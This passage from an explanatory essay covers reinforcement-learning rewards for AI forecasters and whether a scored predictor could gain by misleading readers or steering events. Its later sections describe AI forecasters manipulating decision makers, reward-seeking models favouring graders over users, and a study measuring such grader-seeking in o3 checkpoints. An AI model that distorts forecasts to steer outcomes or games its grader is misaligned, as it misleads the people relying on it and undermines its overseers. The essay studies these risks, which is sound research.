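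The model answered correctly about 75% of the time when it learned from the answers themselves, 65% when it learned from random draws and 67.5% when it learned only the format. Levy concluded that the noise was usually harmful. Learning from the answers clearly helped, but the 2.5-point gap between random draws and format alone is only as large as the standard deviation across repeated runs.

Levy also used standard GRPO. With random draws, this algorithm would tend to push a correct answer of 40 down towards 0, so it may have caused some of the damage, rather than the noise.

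Larger experiments have since had more success training on outcomes alone. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27% and halved its calibration error. Thinking Machines got clear improvements from only 1,024 questions. Noise makes training less efficient, but a developer with enough resolved questions doesn't need to know the true probabilities.

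### Rewarding a match with past frequencies

In some fields, past results give a fair estimate of an event's true chance. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. They first used the final result as the reward after each play, but this failed. A single result is a noisy target, and the updates also corrupted the model's written reasoning.

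They then replaced the result with the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. Suppose teams in a certain position have a 70% chance of winning. A single result, 0 or 1, typically differs from that chance by 46 percentage points, while the win rate in 100 independent past games typically differs from it by less than 5.

Singh and colleagues also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning. In one version, the model gave its forecast without any reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning first, but the updates applied only to the forecast. Ordinary training had damaged the reasoning that led to the forecast, and the second version preserved it.

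The model that forecast directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no special training. But the general-purpose model and a simple table of estimates both matched its Brier score. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small advantage over all three to live information about the game that the others didn't have.

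The equal score in the table suggests a limit to this kind of reward. Suppose teams in a certain position have won 70% of the time, but this team's quarterback has just been injured and the model correctly estimates its chance at 50%. The model's reward is still highest if it forecasts 70%, unless the past games in the comparison also involved an injured quarterback. Limiting the comparison to such games would account for the injury but leave fewer games to count.

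Past games also contain less information than the number of plays suggests, because all the plays in one game share the same final result. A hundred plays from one game are much less informative than a hundred plays from different games. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) uses simulated games to show how hard it is to estimate win probabilities accurately from such data.

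### Training a model to match a market price

Most political and economic events have no table of similar cases, but they may have a market price, which is available immediately even when the event is years away. Levy gave three sizes of Qwen model a short news summary for each of the 512 most heavily traded questions on Polymarket. The reward for each forecast was the log score it would earn on average if the market price were the true probability.

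After training, the three model sizes averaged between −0.42 and −0.31 on this measure, while the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, scored −0.62. These figures measure how closely the models matched the market, not how well they predicted events. The largest trained model did no better than the other two, which suggests that the news summaries limited all three. One summary wrongly concluded that a market on the Israel–Iran ceasefire had resolved "yes", and the trained model forecast 100% while the market price was 0.6%.

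The main drawback of this reward is that a model can't gain from having better information than the market. If the price is 60% and the model has good evidence for 70%, it gets the highest reward by forecasting 60%. A reward based half on the price and half on the outcome would move the best forecast only to 65%. A market scoring rule avoids this problem because its payments still depend on the outcome.

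A model trained on prices also learns the market's mistakes. If events priced at 10% happen only 6% of the time, a model that matches prices will still forecast 10%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reviews evidence that prices tend to be too high for unlikely outcomes and too low for likely ones, and that this bias was worse for events further in the future. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) identifies two systematic errors in 23 million sports trades on the American exchange Kalshi.

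Biased market prices are still worth using when the developer has few outcomes. Suppose the market is 4 percentage points too high on a kind of question whose true chance is 70%. The observed frequency in 130 independent questions would typically be off by the same amount, so the price is the better guide only when the developer has fewer outcomes than that.

A developer could also score a forecast against the market price a week or a month later. If the price is 60% today and the model has found evidence for 70% that traders will soon notice, the later price should average about 70%, so an honest forecast would get the highest reward on average. This would reward the model for finding information before traders do, without making the developer wait years for the outcome. The model would get no reward for information that traders still hadn't noticed by the later date.

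## Can an accurately scored predictor still gain by misleading people or steering events?

The proofs that proper scoring rules reward honesty assume that a forecast doesn't change the event it predicts, just as a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy listed among his assumptions in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the buyer can influence the event. Forecasts about human behaviour can break this assumption, because people read them and react.

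Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In this example, publishing a forecast of r makes the chance of a run

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterwards | Average Brier loss |
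|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, meaning that each matches the chance of a run once people have read it. But the forecast with the lowest loss is 100%, which overstates the chance and makes a run nearly certain. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 100%, but this lowers the forecast with the lowest loss only to about 97%.

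The expected Brier loss for a forecaster who believes p and reports r is still (r − p)² + p(1 − p), but the second term, which measures how unpredictable the event is, now depends on the report. Raising the report from 10% to 100% adds 0.003 to the first term, which measures inaccuracy, but cuts the second from 0.090 to 0.051. The forecaster therefore gains by making the event easier to predict, regardless of the effect on the bank's customers.

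### Predict-O-Matic and some real cases

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is about a forecasting system that is meant only to be accurate but ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. It also has an incentive to favor predictable outcomes, however terrible. In the story, prediction markets can create the opposite incentive, to bring about unlikely events, because someone can bet on such an event cheaply and then cause it.

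Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* includes a case from July 2017, when an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica released a poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, a share that paid $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 the next day, then recovered to 70. Someone who knew the poll was fake could have profited by buying at the bottom. In a chat room for PredictIt users, someone claiming to have started the firm boasted about the publicity. The firm denied that it had set out to move the market, and a political scientist who followed the affair thought the main motive was to fool the press.

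A forecast can also help prevent the event it describes. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put Ebola cases as high as 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The actual number was far lower, partly because the forecast helped prompt an international response. A forecaster paid for accuracy against the final count would have lost heavily by issuing this warning, even if it saved many lives.

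The effect of election forecasts is harder to establish. Sempere thinks overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 plausibly kept some of her supporters at home, but offers no direct evidence. There is better evidence that forecasts affected James Comey, then director of the FBI. He later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win, and that this was a factor in his decision to tell Congress about newly reopened inquiries into her emails.

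In the least common cases, a predictor makes the world more uniform. Sempere gives the example of governments that imposed permanent surnames, which made it easier to predict how many people they could tax or conscript, and he asked readers for more examples. In a separate list, *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* (2020), he describes such problems as the result of pursuing relative accuracy too well, when society wanted something better. But nobody in these cases was paid by a proper scoring rule, so although they show that forecasts can change events, they don't show that a scoring rule has led anyone to change events on purpose.

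### How far can the best forecast stray?

The distortion depends on how strongly the forecast affects the event. Suppose that publishing 70% leaves the chance of an event at 70%, so 70% is the honest forecast. If the published forecast is higher or lower, the chance moves part of the way with it. These are the best forecasts under the Brier score:

| Effect of adding 10 points to the forecast | Best forecast | Chance that results | Average Brier loss |
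|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| 1 point | 72.5% | 70.3% | 0.2095 |
| 2 points | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2073 |
| 3 points | 85% | 74.5% | 0.2010 |
| 4 points | 100% | 82% | 0.1800 |

A forecaster with little influence therefore has little to gain from exaggerating. In the second row, doing so improves the average score by only 0.0005, a difference that would take an enormous number of questions to detect.

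Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a case with only one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. They also give upper limits on the error. For the same amount of influence, the limit for the log score is less than half the limit for the Brier score.

On a yes-or-no question, an organiser who knows the most a forecast can influence the outcome can design a payment rule that keeps the error as small as desired, but the penalties for misreporting become very uneven. Suppose raising the forecast by 10 percentage points moves the event's chance by 3 points. One rule that keeps the error within one point makes a small misreport near 67% cost the forecaster about 150 times as much as the same misreport near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some such imbalance is unavoidable and that it grows exponentially as the permitted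 error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

A nearly honest forecaster may still prefer one honest forecast to another. If the scoring rule pays more at high probabilities, the newspaper's system would forecast 90% rather than 10%. Both forecasts are honest, but only the 10% forecast leaves the bank fairly safe. The organiser could make the rule pay more at low probabilities instead, but would first have to decide which outcome is better.

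### Scoring advice

Forecasts also affect events when someone asks for advice and acts on it. Suppose the market organiser can hold the market in a park, where it has a 50% chance of making a profit, or in a car park, where the chance is 25%. An adviser forecasts the chance at each site. The organiser picks the site with the higher forecast and pays the adviser the log score for that site.

If the adviser is honest, the organiser holds the market in the park, and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If the adviser instead says the park has only a 20% chance of success, the organiser chooses the car park. Failure is easier to predict there, so the adviser's expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody discovers the lie, because the market never opens in the park.

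These numbers come from an example by Othman and Sandholm, as retold in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024). Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule for a single adviser solves the problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option that looks best.

One solution is to choose at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that getting honest forecasts for every option requires giving each one some chance of being chosen. The organiser might pick the better-looking site 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, then divide the adviser's score by the chance that the chosen site had of being picked. Both sites then count equally towards the adviser's expected pay, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the choice. But the organiser must sometimes take the worse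 option, and few people would accept even a 1% chance of a disastrous one. The payment for the rare choice is also a hundred times the ordinary score.

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) instead gives the adviser a stake in the market's success. Suppose the organiser sells shares that each pay $1 if the market makes a profit. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An adviser who recommends the park buys about 50 shares and expects to gain about $12. One who recommends the car park buys about 25 and expects to gain about $3. So the adviser does best by recommending the park, and the organiser can infer the chance of a profit there from the number of shares the adviser buys.

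Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every payment rule that never rewards bad advice works like a gift or sale of such shares. Such a rule can give advisers a positive reason to reveal the expected value of the recommended option, but nothing else. An extra reward for predicting how much profits will vary, for instance, would give advisers a reason to favour predictable options. The organiser also has to state what each outcome is worth. If there are several advisers, none should be able to bet against the project, or they could gain from its failure, as some tipsters gain from their followers' losses.

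### Removing the incentive to steer

A more direct remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 that AI systems should forecast situations they can't influence. The newspaper could randomly choose one in twenty forecasts to seal until the outcome is known, and reward the system only for those. The system would then do best by stating how likely a run would be if nobody read the forecast.

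A forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published is a useful warning in an epidemic, because it tells people what will happen unless they act, but in the bank example it can give readers the wrong number. If the chance of a run is 30% without a forecast, publishing that figure lowers the chance to 24.6%. Forecasts also can't help anyone while they are sealed, and the developer gets a reward from only a twentieth of the forecasts.

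Hudson's remedy is to score two advisers against each other, as with Dana and Emil. If both have the same information, moving the market to a more predictable site raises both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. The organiser takes the higher of the two forecasts for each site. If Dana gives the park a 20% chance and Emil honestly gives it 50%, the organiser still chooses the park, and Dana can expect to score 0.22 less than Emil.

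Hudson tested this on small simulated decisions with eight possible actions. Training could account for how each forecast affected the decision maker's choice. Models trained without a rival learned to manipulate that choice. They became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With rivals, both accuracy and results kept improving. Training with rivals also reduced manipulation that models had already learned.

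The proof assumes the advisers have the same information. Suppose both know the park has a 50% chance, but only Dana knows the car park has a 25% chance. Emil thinks it has 45%. If the organiser averages their forecasts, Dana can say 15% for the park, which makes the car park look better (35% against 32.5%). She then expects to beat Emil by 0.09, because she knows more about the car park. If she had been honest, they would have tied. Competition can also discourage forecasters from sharing information, as it does on forecasting platforms.

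The developer of a language model can avoid these arrangements by rewarding only forecasts of past events, since a forecast can't change what has already happened. Most experiments that train models to forecast do this. But the model then gets no practice at predicting how people will react to its forecasts. If the developer later retrains it on events that its published forecasts did affect, the forecasts it ends up with can depend on where it started. In the bank example, a system that starts at 70% and repeatedly corrects its forecast to the latest chance of a run will drift up to 90%, while one that starts at 50% will drift down to 10%. Both end up honest, but the first has made a run very likely without any incentive to do so.

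### Does training reward steering?

When a model learns from live events, the answer depends on the training method. Some methods hold the outcome fixed and ask which forecast would have scored better against it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these methods lead towards honest forecasts if training converges. Policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, reinforce whichever forecasts earned more reward, including any that did so by changing the outcome.

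GRPO compares rollouts within a group, which can cancel much of this effect because a real event happens only once and all the rollouts share its outcome. Suppose one rollout forecasts a 100% chance of a bank run, another forecasts 10%, and a newspaper publishes one of the forecasts at random. Whichever forecast is published, its rollout has the higher expected reward, by 0.71 for the 100% forecast and 0.81 for the 10% forecast. Training therefore favours 10% on average. If each forecast had its own bank and its own readers, the average loss would be 0.054 for the 100% forecast and 0.090 for the 10% forecast, so training would favour 100%.

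Developers also compare whole models, which may have separate users and affect separate events. Hudson warns that selection among models, or competition between companies, could favour models that steer events, even if no single training update favours steering. A developer could therefore remove the incentive to steer from training, then bring it back by keeping whichever deployed model had the best record.

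If a forecaster is rewarded only for predicting past events, though, steering never increases its reward. This is the strongest reason to expect that a trained forecaster won't try it. Turner describes training as strengthening the computations that led to reward, which in this case are the ones that predict fixed outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a model may report what it expects without considering the forecast's effects.

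The parallel between pay and reward is weakest here. A person paid by the Brier score can read the contract, realise that a 100% forecast of a bank's failure would start a run and make the forecast come true, and publish it to earn more. A model in use usually receives no reward, so it has nothing to gain from steering events unless training has given it a goal that extends beyond the training questions. Hudson considers it possible that a model trained only on past events would learn to aim for a good score, and later be used where it knows its forecasts affect the outcome.

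A predictor's incentive to mislead people or steer events would depend partly on its exact goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a model that wants high reward in the current episode, and argues that some related motives are at least about as plausible. A forecaster that cared only about the current episode would have little reason to influence an event next year if it expected no score for it. One that wanted developers to keep using it might care about its record long afterwards.

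### Evidence from models that seek reward

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect from a model's good performance, because a model that seeks reward and one that aims to help will often behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two aims by changing what models believed about their graders.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward code in style A while users or developers prefer style B, and the second learned the reverse. If the first copy then used style A 80% of the time and the second used it 30% of the time, the model would favour the graders' preference by 50 percentage points. Comparing the copies helps to rule out that the articles merely made one style more familiar.

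Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed near zero. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the model believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's.

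They also checked the method on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit faulty rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Mantic and Turtel et al. both trained their forecasters from gpt-oss-120b, so their models may have been somewhat sensitive to graders from the beginning. Nobody has shown whether forecasting rewards increase or reduce that sensitivity.

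These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model try to satisfy its grader, which weakens the argument that training on past events is enough to prevent steering. But they concern coding and honesty about tasks, not probabilities, and the models could satisfy the grader just by changing their answers. To steer an event, a forecaster would also have to work out how readers would react, expect a score afterwards, and prefer that score to giving readers an accurate number.

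Accuracy on past events can't reveal whether a forecaster would mislead people or steer events, because an honest model and a reward-seeking one would both do best by giving the same forecasts. A better test would give a model pairs of questions with the same evidence, and tell it that one forecast will stay sealed while the other will be published and affect the event. Researchers would choose events whose probability stays the same, say 70%, when the honest forecast is published. If the model forecast 70% in sealed cases and 85% in public ones, but only when it expected to be scored, it would probably be steering.
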